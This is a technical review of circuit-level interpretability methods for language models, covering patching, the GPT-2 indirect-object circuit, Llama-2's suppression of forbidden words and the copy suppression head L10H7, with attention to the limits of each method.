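# The limits of circuit-level explanations of language model behaviour and the cost of explaining components

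## The parts of a language model and what a circuit claims

A circuit-level explanation of a language model identifies which of the model's internal parts help produce a particular behaviour, what each part computes, and how the output of one feeds into the next. Researchers look for such explanations in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to recover the procedure a trained network carries out. Developers design the training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, but they do not write the procedure itself. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers often only partly meet this demanding standard.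 For example, researchers studying how Meta's language model Llama-2 avoids a word that its prompt forbids identified 35 of the model's 1,057 components as involved, but did not fully explain any of the attention heads among them.

### From a sentence to a sum

Take the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most readers would continue it with "Mary". A language model receives the sentence as a row of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its fixed vocabulary (fourteen of them here, counting the comma), and it returns a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. This raw score is the logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

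P(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ_v exp(logit(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so a single logit has no meaning on its own scale. A difference between two logits does: logit(Mary) − logit(John) equals the logarithm of P(Mary)/P(John).

A transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, Llama-2 and most of their successors, turns tokens into logits. It first represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The components in each layer then add further vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself, but every component takes its input from it and adds its output back, so later components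 can use the output of earlier ones.

An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. At the final "to", a head gives each of the fourteen positions a weight, with the weights summing to one, and then adds up a transformed copy of what stands at each position in proportion to its weight. Write x_i for the vector at the current position, x_j for the vector at some position j up to and including it, and d for a constant that depends on the head's size. Then:

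weight on j = softmax over positions of (x_i · W_QK · x_j / √d)

output at i = Σ_j (weight on j) × (x_j · W_OV)

The matrix W_QK (query-key) is the head's QK circuit, which determines the positions it attends to. The matrix W_OV (output-value) is its OV circuit, which determines what it writes once it attends to a position. ("Circuit" has a narrower sense here than in the rest of the subject, where it means a set of whole components.) Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is completely separable from what it moves, which makes heads much easier to explain. Suppose a head attends from the final "to" to "Mary", and its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever name is at the attended position. The OV half of the explanation need not mention Mary and should hold equally for Alice. The QK half still has to explain why the head attends to Mary rather than John, whose name appears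 twice.

The other kind of component is the MLP, or multilayer perceptron. Each layer has one, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output back. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and said they had had much less success in understanding them.

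Because components only ever add, the vector at the last position after the last layer is a plain sum. The step from that vector to the logits is a multiplication by one more matrix, the unembedding, which holds a vector u_w for every token w. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out the consequence:

logit(w) = x_0 · u_w + Σ_heads (head output · u_w) + Σ_MLPs (MLP output · u_w)

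with x_0 for the vector that the final "to" had on entering the model. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its sum therefore has 144 terms from heads, 12 from MLPs and one from x_0, or 157 in all. The next-token distribution is the softmax of this sum.

Mary's lead over John is the sum of 157 terms, so we can find each component's contribution by multiplying its output by u_Mary − u_John. A component that raises both names' logits equally contributes nothing, which is useful because a general preference for names at this point in the sentence doesn't determine which name the model favours. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference partly for this reason. A component that adds 2 to a logit does so whatever the other components contribute, but the resulting change in probability can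 be 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability.

This decomposition has two limits. Models rescale the total before the unembedding, and the scale depends on all the terms together, so the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed at its value for the given prompt. The more serious limit is that the sum includes only each component's direct contribution to the output. A head in layer 7 may write nothing that favours either name and still determine which one the model predicts, by changing where a head in layer 9 attends. Detecting such indirect effects requires intervening on the model's components.

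### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, to see how the model's output changes. Zero is a poor choice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. Replacing the output with its average keeps that constant and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. The choice of prompts to average over matters a lot. The paper used sentences with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John, because an average over sentences in which one name always occurs twice would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

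Patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on the sentence with three unrelated names, stores the output of one head, and reruns the original sentence with the stored output in that head's place. If Mary's lead shrinks, the head carried some of the information that differs between the two prompts. Patching doesn't detect information the prompts share. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses those that make the answer a country. The results also provide no evidence about behaviour on kinds of prompt that weren't tested.

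Patching can run in two directions. Putting a component's output from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether its normal output is necessary for the behaviour, while putting the normal output into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different answers, though people tend to treat them as interchangeable. Suppose a component C works only when A and B both supply the right input. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one of them does not bring it back. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm because B still supplies the right input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model where the ablation acts on the weights. In that model, sufficiency under patching and necessity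 under ablation depend on different quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

So both tools provide causal evidence, which is stronger than observing that a head attends to "Mary". The evidence applies to one intervention on one set of prompts, with the rest of the model in a particular state.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences, a task they called indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people, repeats one of them as the subject of the main clause, and stops where the other (the indirect object) should come. They generated the sentences by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time,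 with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, since other words can follow too.

The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare with. It reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. This figure is probably lower than 99.3 per cent because accuracy is defined differently, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" while ranking some third word above both.

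In this report, a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that someone claims carries out a behaviour. The term first applied to connections between features (human-interpretable properties of the input), and later work extended it to whole components such as heads, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 heads implements a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

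Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. Their method, path patching, confines the change to chosen routes, so that a head's direct effect on one target does not mix with its effects through other heads. They first patched the direct route from every head to the logits, which singled out a handful of heads in the last few layers. Three of these lowered the logit difference sharply when patched. The three heads attend to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59, and Wang and colleagues called them name movers. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend, and continued in this way back to the start of the sentence.

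| Kind of head | Number | Role in the running sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attends from the final "to" to "Mary" and raises that name's logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attends in a similar way but lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition |
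| Induction | 4 | Signals the repetition by another route, through the word after the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2 | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it, for the induction heads |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Takes over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the repeated subject) select between the two names. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in these heads' output, the repeated name's identity and its position, by patching in outputs from sentences that scrambled or inverted one or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and a scrambled name signal counts as 0. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as identity. When both signals were inverted, the model preferred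 "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" with both intact.

Negative name movers are harder to explain. They make the correct answer less likely, and patching them out improves the model's performance on the task. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's predictions, which limits the penalty in training when a confident guess is wrong.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check for copies they had overlooked, they ablated all three name movers together and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, most of which had contributed only slightly before, now supplied the name, and the negative heads pushed against it less. The researchers did not establish why this happens, but they suggested dropout as a possible cause. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training,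 which favours spare capacity.

Wang and colleagues put the circuit's size at 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of a head and a word position, but it includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 per cent. The circuit consists only of heads. The MLPs kept running in all the main experiments, and when the researchers ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Faithfulness tests measure whether the 26 heads reproduce the full model's behaviour when the other heads are ablated.

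### Locating and explaining

The study of Mary and John contains two kinds of result that are easily confused. Locating measures the average change in the output, over a set of prompts, when one intervenes on a given component. Explaining gives a rule that a person can state and that predicts the component's output on prompts outside the set. Ferrando and colleagues make much the same distinction when they write that a full understanding requires both finding the relevant parts and comprehending what information each of them extracts and processes.

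Wang and colleagues have both a number and a rule for the name movers. The number comes from path patching. The rule is that these heads write the name they attend to. The researchers tested the rule without using attention, by passing name tokens through each head's OV circuit and checking whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

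Wang and colleagues measure the effects of other heads but give only a partial rule for what they do. They list the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads among the things they do not understand, so the QK half of the account is missing for the heads that make the selection. Induction heads are well known elsewhere for continuing a sequence that has appeared before. In this circuit their output serves as a pointer to a position, but the study did not investigate how.

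The scores are also less reliable than they look, because each describes a component in only one state of the model. A name mover has a large direct effect on the logits, yet removing all three barely reduces the model's performance. A backup head scores low while the name movers are present and high once they are removed. Each score is correct for the state in which it was measured, but nobody could predict the change from the scores alone.

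A rule can be used to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the first mention of John and Mary and the clause in which John hands something over. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length does not explain the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads behave on these passages in ways their analysis does not cover.

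Software can now do much of the work of locating a circuit's parts, but when Sharkey and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2025, describing what those parts do still depended on intuition and custom experiments. They judged a description by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. For example, we can't use a name mover head's patching score to predict what the head would write in a sentence with four names. If we know where the head attends, we can make that prediction from the description "writes the name it attends to", so the description can turn out to be false.

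## Locating the components that suppress an answer

Llama-2 completes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California". When its instructions forbid that word, it often gives a wrong answer instead. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied Mary and John, tried to find which components lower the forbidden word's score and how they do it. Earlier circuit studies had mostly looked at a model doing a single task, but developers train deployed models towards aims that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Here the conflict is between answering truthfully and obeying the ban.

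### Competing and non-competing prompts

Each prompt in the study has a system prompt and a user message. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes first, tells the model that it is an obedient assistant, must answer truthfully in a single word, and may not say one particular word. The user message is the beginning of a factual statement from CounterFact, an existing collection of such statements, and the model has to finish it.

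Each fact comes with three forbidden words. For the Golden Gate Bridge they are "California", "Florida" and "floor". Forbidding "California" gives a competing prompt, because the truthful answer breaks the ban. The other two words give non-competing prompts, on which the model can tell the truth and obey. The prompts differ only in the forbidden word, so any difference between the model's runs comes from that word. A prompt with no ban would be a worse comparison, because some components may respond to any prohibition and would then look like suppressors of "California".

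The wrong answers give a first hint about the mechanism. On a competing prompt, the model's top answer is reliably the one that ranked just below the right answer and its near-copies on the non-competing prompt. For example, if the non-competing ranking is "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT", "Tennis", then a model forbidden to say "Football" will answer "Tennis". This is consistent with the model retrieving the fact as usual while some components lower the rank of the right answer and its variants. If the ban disrupted retrieval, the rest of the ranking would probably change too.

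The dataset has 2,634 prompts, and Wang and colleagues applied two filters. The first keeps a fact only if the model gives the right answer a probability above 50 per cent under both non-competing bans. The second keeps a fact only if the odds of the right answer, p/(1−p) where p is its probability, are at least 100 times lower under the competing ban than under either non-competing ban.

This second filter affects the study's headline figure, which is that forbidding the right answer cuts its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. That average excludes every fact with a factor below 100, so it measures how strongly Llama-2 suppresses a word on facts where suppression is strong, and we can't use it to estimate how well the model obeys in general. Filtering makes sense when looking for a circuit, since a large effect is easier to trace, but the circuit it leads to is likewise for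 facts where suppression is strong. Even a hundredfold cut doesn't guarantee that the model obeys. If the model gives "California" a probability of 99.9 per cent, the odds are 999 to 1, and a hundredfold cut leaves them at about 10 to 1, so the model would still say the forbidden word 91 per cent of the time.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran a similar task on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and kept the failures. The study used 2,500 prompts with one-word answers and drew 16 answers to each under a ban on the expected word. When the model had less than a 20 per cent chance of giving that word without the ban, 5 per cent of the answers broke the ban. When the chance was 80 per cent or more, 44 per cent did. In this second group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average where the model's most likely answer obeyed it, and by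 only 0.19 where it didn't. (Part of this gap is built in, as Rana points out, because a failure is by definition a case in which the word stays likely.)

For a word that starts with a probability of 0.95, a fall of 0.19 cuts the odds only about sixfold, far less than a hundredfold. The first of the two Llama-2 filters selects facts the model is confident about, where a ban is most likely to fail, and the second removes the facts on which the ban had little effect. Qwen's failure rates may not hold for Llama-2, but they give some idea of how many failures such a filter can hide.

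### Measuring suppression in log-odds

To compare suppression across facts, Wang and colleagues used log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Their example is a word whose probability rises from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. Its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only about 0.01, but its odds go from 99:1 to 999,999:1. In base 10, the log-odds rise from about 2 to about 6. To produce this change, the word's logit has to rise by 9.22 while all the others stay the same, which is a large change inside the model. The logit would have to fall by the same amount to take a word from 1 per cent to 0.0001 per cent. Log-probability would show that fall clearly, but the difference in probability would again be less than one percentage point.

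Log-odds also have a simple relation to logits. In natural logarithms,

log-odds(w) = logit(w) − log Σ_{v≠w} exp(logit(v))

where the sum runs over every token except w. Raising the logit of w by some amount, with the others fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly that amount. The study of Mary and John used the difference between two logits, which works when there is one rival answer. A forbidden word has no single rival, since any other word obeys the ban, so it makes sense to compare it with all the alternatives together.

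The study reports its effects in base-10 log odds, so a fall of 1 means the odds dropped to a tenth of what they were. The last column of the table shows how the average fall would change the probability of an answer that started at 95 per cent.

| Model | Average fall in log-odds | Factor by which the odds fall | 95 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 3.055 | about 1,135 | 1.6 per cent |
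| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.26 | about 18,200 | 0.1 per cent |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 3.78 | about 6,030 | 0.3 per cent |

These factors are geometric means, because the researchers averaged the logarithms. A few facts with very large drops therefore affect them less than they would an ordinary average. The middle-sized model shows the largest effect, so suppression doesn't grow steadily with size.

### First-order patching

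The next-word probabilities depend on the residual stream at the last position, which in Llama-2-7b is a sum of 1,057 vectors. One is the vector that the last token had on entering the model, 1,024 come from attention heads (32 layers of 32) and 32 come from MLPs. Whatever the model does to suppress a word has to reach the output through this sum. Wang and colleagues therefore asked how much each term contributes, using what they call first-order patching:

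importance of component i = average of [ LO_a( r_i(C) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(N) ) − LO_a( Σ_j r_j(N) ) ]

C is a competing prompt and N a non-competing prompt about the same fact, a is the right answer, and the average is over many such pairs. Component j adds the vector r_j at the last position, so r_j(N) is what it adds for the non-competing prompt. LO_a applies the model's final steps to a total vector by rescaling it, multiplying it by the unembedding and applying softmax. It then takes the log-odds of the right answer, counting upper-case and lower-case versions as the same answer.

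The second term in the brackets is therefore the model's ordinary log-odds for "California" when the forbidden word is a different one, such as "Florida". The first term is the same calculation with one of the 1,057 vectors replaced by its counterpart from the run in which "California" is forbidden. If the replacement lowers the log-odds, the difference is negative and the component suppresses the answer. A score of −0.5 in base 10 would mean that this component alone divides the odds by about three.

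Wang and colleagues interpret each component's output as evidence about what the next word should be. A component's score is then a log Bayes factor, the amount by which changing that evidence shifts the log-odds. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so the scores of independent components would add up too. Wang and colleagues measured only first-order effects because the scores would overlap if exchanging one component's output could also change what later components write.

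Because nothing in the model runs again after the exchange, the score measures only a component's direct effect on the output, and only through what it writes at the last position. A head might, for example, mark a word as forbidden at that word's position in the system prompt. Even if later heads depended on it completely, this work would add nothing to its score. First-order patching would also give low scores to the S-inhibition heads in the circuit for Mary and John, although they select the name. The components at the top of the Llama-2 ranking are therefore the ones that directly suppress the forbidden word. The highest-ranked heads attend to that word and make it less likely, but the ranking doesn't show what makes them attend to it.

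The exchange also goes only from the competing run into the non-competing one, so it tests whether the components are sufficient to produce suppression, not whether they are necessary for it.

### What the number 35 counts

After ranking all 1,057 components, Wang and colleagues exchanged the top one, then the top two together, and so on to the end of the list. Exchanging every component gives the total of the competing run, so the curve must end at the full suppression effect, but it already reaches that level at 35 components. These are 28 attention heads, under 3 per cent of the model's heads, and 7 MLPs, more than a fifth of its MLPs. The researchers prioritised the heads because they wanted to follow how information moves between words, and left the MLPs for later work.

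Of the 1,022 components outside the 35 that suppress the answer, some do the opposite and raise the forbidden word's score on competing prompts. The full effect is therefore the suppression minus what these components add back. They come last in the ranking, and the curve changes sharply when they are included. The researchers guess that these are "Waluigi components", a name taken from an online essay on how models asked to play one character can slip into its opposite.

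In an invented example where effects simply add, all the suppressing components together lower the log-odds by 5, the opposing ones raise them by 2, and the net effect is a fall of 3. Counting down from the strongest suppressor, the total reaches a fall of 3 well before the suppressors run out. The weaker suppressors lower the log-odds by another 2, which the opposing components at the bottom of the ranking cancel. Likewise, 35 is the point in the ranking at which the combined effect of the strongest suppressors matches the net effect. A full account of the behaviour would also have to explain the weaker suppressors and everything that works against suppression.

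Wang and colleagues compared the cumulative curve with the sum of the individual scores and found that exchanging components together has a larger effect than the sum predicts. The sum stays close to the curve while few components are exchanged, and the match is better in the two larger models.

The formula for log-odds shows one way this can happen. Suppose the exponentiated logits of the alternatives to "California" add up to a total weight of 100, of which "Nevada" accounts for 1. A component that multiplies the weight of "Nevada" by 10 raises the total to 109 and lowers the log-odds of "California" by 0.04. A second component with the same effect would also score 0.04 on its own. Together they multiply the weight of "Nevada" by 100, which raises the total to 199 and lowers the log-odds by 0.30, about four times the sum of their single scores. The study doesn't establish whether this happens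 in Llama-2. But as long as scores depend on which other components have already changed, a ranking by single scores can put a component too low. For the same reason, the 35 components may not be the smallest sufficient set.

The counts for the larger models are nearly the same, at 36 for 13b and 34 for 70b. Counted the same way, the 13b model has 1,641 components (40 layers of 40 heads, plus the MLPs and the initial vector) and the 70b model has 5,201 (80 layers of 64 heads). The share needed falls from 3.3 per cent in the smallest model to 2.2 per cent in 13b and 0.7 per cent in 70b. For a researcher who has to explain every component on the list, the absolute number matters more than the share, and on this task it stays about the same as the model grows.

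### High scores and uncertain roles

A component can rank high for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study. This is easiest to see with attention weights, which are convenient for ranking because the model already computes them and no intervention is needed. If a model uses a word it was told not to use, we might look for heads that put a lot of attention on the word and little on the "Do not" before it. Rana found this pattern in 90 per cent of the failures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but also in 93 per cent of the successes. Someone who examined only the failures could have taken the pattern for an explanation, even though it does not distinguish failures from successes.

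Averaging over heads can also hide differences between them. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, took their question from a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. They measured how much attention went to words associated with the white bear. If heads attend to these words because the white bear is banned, a ban on flowers should produce less of this attention.

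The share of attention hardly differed on average between prompts that banned the concept itself (0.0104) and prompts that banned something else (0.0095, p = .55). However, this comparison uses only seven pairs of prompts, whereas the comparison with prompts that ask for the concept uses 129. The confidence interval runs from about 17 per cent less attention to about 38 per cent more, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a sizeable one.

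Head 4 in layer 14 gave the concept's words 0.053 more attention under the direct ban than under the unrelated one, with a p-value of .0057. But Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so about six would reach a p-value this small by chance even if none responded to the ban. The larger comparison, between the direct ban and prompts that ask for the concept, provides better evidence. The same head had the largest increase there, and two more of the five leading heads from the smaller comparison were among the top ten. Both comparisons use the same data from the direct ban, so they aren't independent, but the overlap makes chance a less likely explanation.

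Even so, Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against treating attention as a measure of causal influence, and their experiments don't show how these heads affect the output. They also excluded from their suppression analyses any generations in which the model used the forbidden concept, so their results, like those for Llama-2, mostly concern cases where the ban worked.

Intervening on components avoids this weakness, but the share of an effect they recover is hard to interpret without a comparison to random components. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied multiple-choice questions with a planted hint that names a wrong option. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 highest-scoring of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the hint's effect on the answer. On its own, this looks much like the Llama-2 result, with a twentieth of the components recovering nearly all of the effect. The study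 then drew random sets of 24 components from the same layers, with the same mix of heads and MLPs. The top 24 recovered 2.85 times as much as these sets, so a random set recovered nearly a third of the effect.

The advantage depended on how the study measured the effect. When Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the whole sequence instead of at a single position in the text, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one randomly chosen component reproduced 104 per cent of the full effect. The proposed reason is that some components matter for producing fluent text of any kind, so disturbing them changes almost any measurement, whether or not they carry information about the hint. A ranking by effect size will put such components near the top, especially when the effect of interest is weak.

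Eftekharizadeh treats the original result for the 24 components as genuine and uses it to show that the method can find a strong effect where one exists. Finding that a small set recovers most of the effect means little unless we also know how much a comparable set would recover. When Eftekharizadeh studied the model's later explanations of its answers instead of the answers themselves, one group of questions gave a promising ratio of 2.42. A separate group gave a ratio of 1.85, below the threshold of 2 fixed in advance, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread.

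These concerns apply less strongly to the Llama-2 study. Its comparison prompts also forbid a word, so a component that only matters for fluent text contributes little to the difference between the runs. It measures effects at one position, where Eftekharizadeh found that they do localise. And if the effects of individual components added up, 35 components chosen at random would account for only about 0.1 of the 3.055 fall in log-odds. But Wang and colleagues compared their 35 components with the whole model, not with other sets of 35 from the same layers. Their prompts would also allow a second control with little extra work. One could exchange the outputs of the same 35 components between the runs that forbid "Florida" and "floor", where nothing should suppress "California", and measure how much the score for "California" changes. A large change would suggest that the components respond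 to the forbidden word in some broader way.

A search can also find no head whose role a person can interpret. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied how models with 2 to 9 billion parameters count letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models were right about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Yet in most layers, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could recover the right count from the word's last token with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Much of this information becomes unavailable somewhere between that token and the end of the prompt.

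The researchers looked for the attention heads that transfer the information needed for the right count. They changed the word or the letter in a prompt, restored one head's original output, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right count returned. The effects were scattered over many layers and were mostly below 5 per cent, even though the averaging method gave extra weight to large effects. The researchers could not interpret the attention patterns of any of the stronger heads they inspected, and they concluded that the information is spread in fragments over many heads.

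A model that guesses may have no counting circuit to find. Datta and colleagues reduced this risk by using only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the original prompt. However, a model that answers "1" to everything will still favour the right count whenever the answer is 1. The classifier's success doesn't show that the model has a counting circuit either, because a vector can contain information that the model doesn't use.

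The same study did find where suppression occurs. It used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, to track how the gap between the wrong answer and the right one grew from layer to layer. When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, the attention heads in the last layer added about 9 percentage points to the gap, the last MLP 8 and the MLP before it 4. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP.

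Rana found that late MLPs are important in the forbidden-word task too, although there they work against the ban. On prompts where the model was confident of the word, the MLP in Qwen2.5-7B's last layer added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes, so most of the layer's difference between failure and success came from the MLP. The 7 MLPs among the 35 components of Llama-2's circuit, which the researchers didn't analyse, may therefore matter more than their share of the count suggests.

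### Concentrated and spread-out circuits

Whether 35 is a lot depends on the numbers for other models and tasks. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of a model's attention predicts how many heads a circuit needs better than the model's size does. In standard attention, every head has its own matrices. In grouped-query attention, which developers adopted to save memory, each head has its own query matrix, but several heads share the matrices that produce keys (what other positions are matched on) and values (what is copied from them). Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He removed heads one after another, always choosing the most damaging, until performance on a task had fallen by 80 per cent.

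| Model | Heads sharing keys and values | Mary and John | Repeated sequences | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last three columns give the number of removals. In the Qwen models, each removal disables six or seven heads, because the study's ablation acts on values that those heads share. Counted by heads, the Qwen models lose six or seven on the sentences about Mary and John, against two to five in Pythia, so the advantage disappears. On repeated sequences, six removals could disable as many as 42 heads. The gap for facts remains very large by either count. For the smallest Qwen model, the text and the table give different numbers of removals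 on facts, eight in one place and one in the other.

Here too, the top heads may be important to the model in general rather than to a particular task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same first-layer head ranks first for both the Mary and John name task and factual recall, and in the 7B model the top heads for these two tasks belong to the same group. Every later layer depends on the output of the first, so disabling half or a quarter of its attention may damage the model in ways unrelated to names or facts. Venkatesh found that removing a randomly chosen head in the middle layers did no harm on the name task, but that control comes from a different layer. Disabling another group in the first layer and testing whether the model can still write ordinary text would be more informative. The models also have only a weak preference for Mary to begin with. Her lead over John ranged from 0.29 to 1.37 in these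 six models, compared with 3.56 in GPT-2 Small, so a small disturbance is enough to remove most of it.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training method and vocabulary, and that only models trained identically apart from the attention design could isolate its effect. The Llama-2 family comes a little closer to such a comparison, because the 70b model uses grouped-query attention while the 7b and 13b models use the standard kind. The count for the forbidden-word task falls only from 36 to 34 in the 70b model. We might expect a much larger drop if grouping concentrated circuits into one or two heads.

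This is weak evidence against the claim, because the two studies count different things. Venkatesh removes heads until the model loses 80 per cent of its performance, which includes the effects of each removal on the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues measure only the heads' direct effects at the last position, and add heads until they match the whole net effect. They also swap each head's output separately, even where heads share keys and values, so a bottleneck in the 70b model's shared matrices would not show up in their count.

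## Explaining what one attention head does

A ranking shows which heads lower a forbidden word's score, but not what each head computes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives probably the fullest published account of a single head, which is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, or L10H7 (layers and heads both count from zero). L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers in the circuit for Mary and John, the heads that lower the score of the correct name. The researchers wanted a rule that holds across the full range of text GPT-2 was trained on, not just on sentences about two people and a shop.

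### Copy suppression in one phrase

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should end with "war". Before layer 10, though, the model is predicting a second "love", since a word that has occurred once in a text often occurs again. L10H7 lowers the score of "love", which lets "war" win. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and divide it into three steps:

1. Copying: earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text ("love").
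2. Attention: from the current position ("and"), the head attends back to that token.
3. Suppression: the head writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

This rule also explains the head's odd behaviour in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers in layer 9 have already written "Mary" into the residual stream, and "Mary" appears in the sentence, so L10H7 attends to it and lowers its score, even though "Mary" is the right answer. The same thing happens on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the right continuation is again a copy and L10H7 lowers the right token's score more than any other head in the model does. Someone who had studied the head only on names might have missed that the rule applies to other tokens too.

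To find where the head matters, McDougall and colleagues replaced its output with its average on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The 5 per cent of cases with the largest effect accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In a sample of these, 80 per cent met three conditions: a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For example, in a passage about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", when the model is predicting the word after the second "Adobe", the head lowers the score for repeating "Adobe".

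These are the cases where the head helps most, so they can suggest a rule but can't show that it holds in general. But L10H7 is convenient to study because most of its effect on the model's performance goes straight to the logits rather than through later components, so an account of what it writes covers most of what it does.

### Reading the weights as tables of tokens

A head's OV and QK circuits are matrices that act on vectors, and a person can't read much from them directly. But if we feed in the vector for one token and read off the result for another, each matrix becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

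For the OV circuit, the entry for tokens v and w is

OV(v, w) = e_v · W_OV · u_w

where e_v stands for token v as it appears at an earlier position and u_w is the unembedding vector of w. The entry gives the change in the logit of w when the head attends fully to v, apart from the model's rescaling. McDougall and colleagues took e_v from the output of the model's first MLP, computed for that token alone. They had a reason for not using the vector with which the token enters the model: deleting that vector from the residual stream just after the first MLP slightly improved GPT-2's predictions, so later layers seem to rely on the MLP's version instead.

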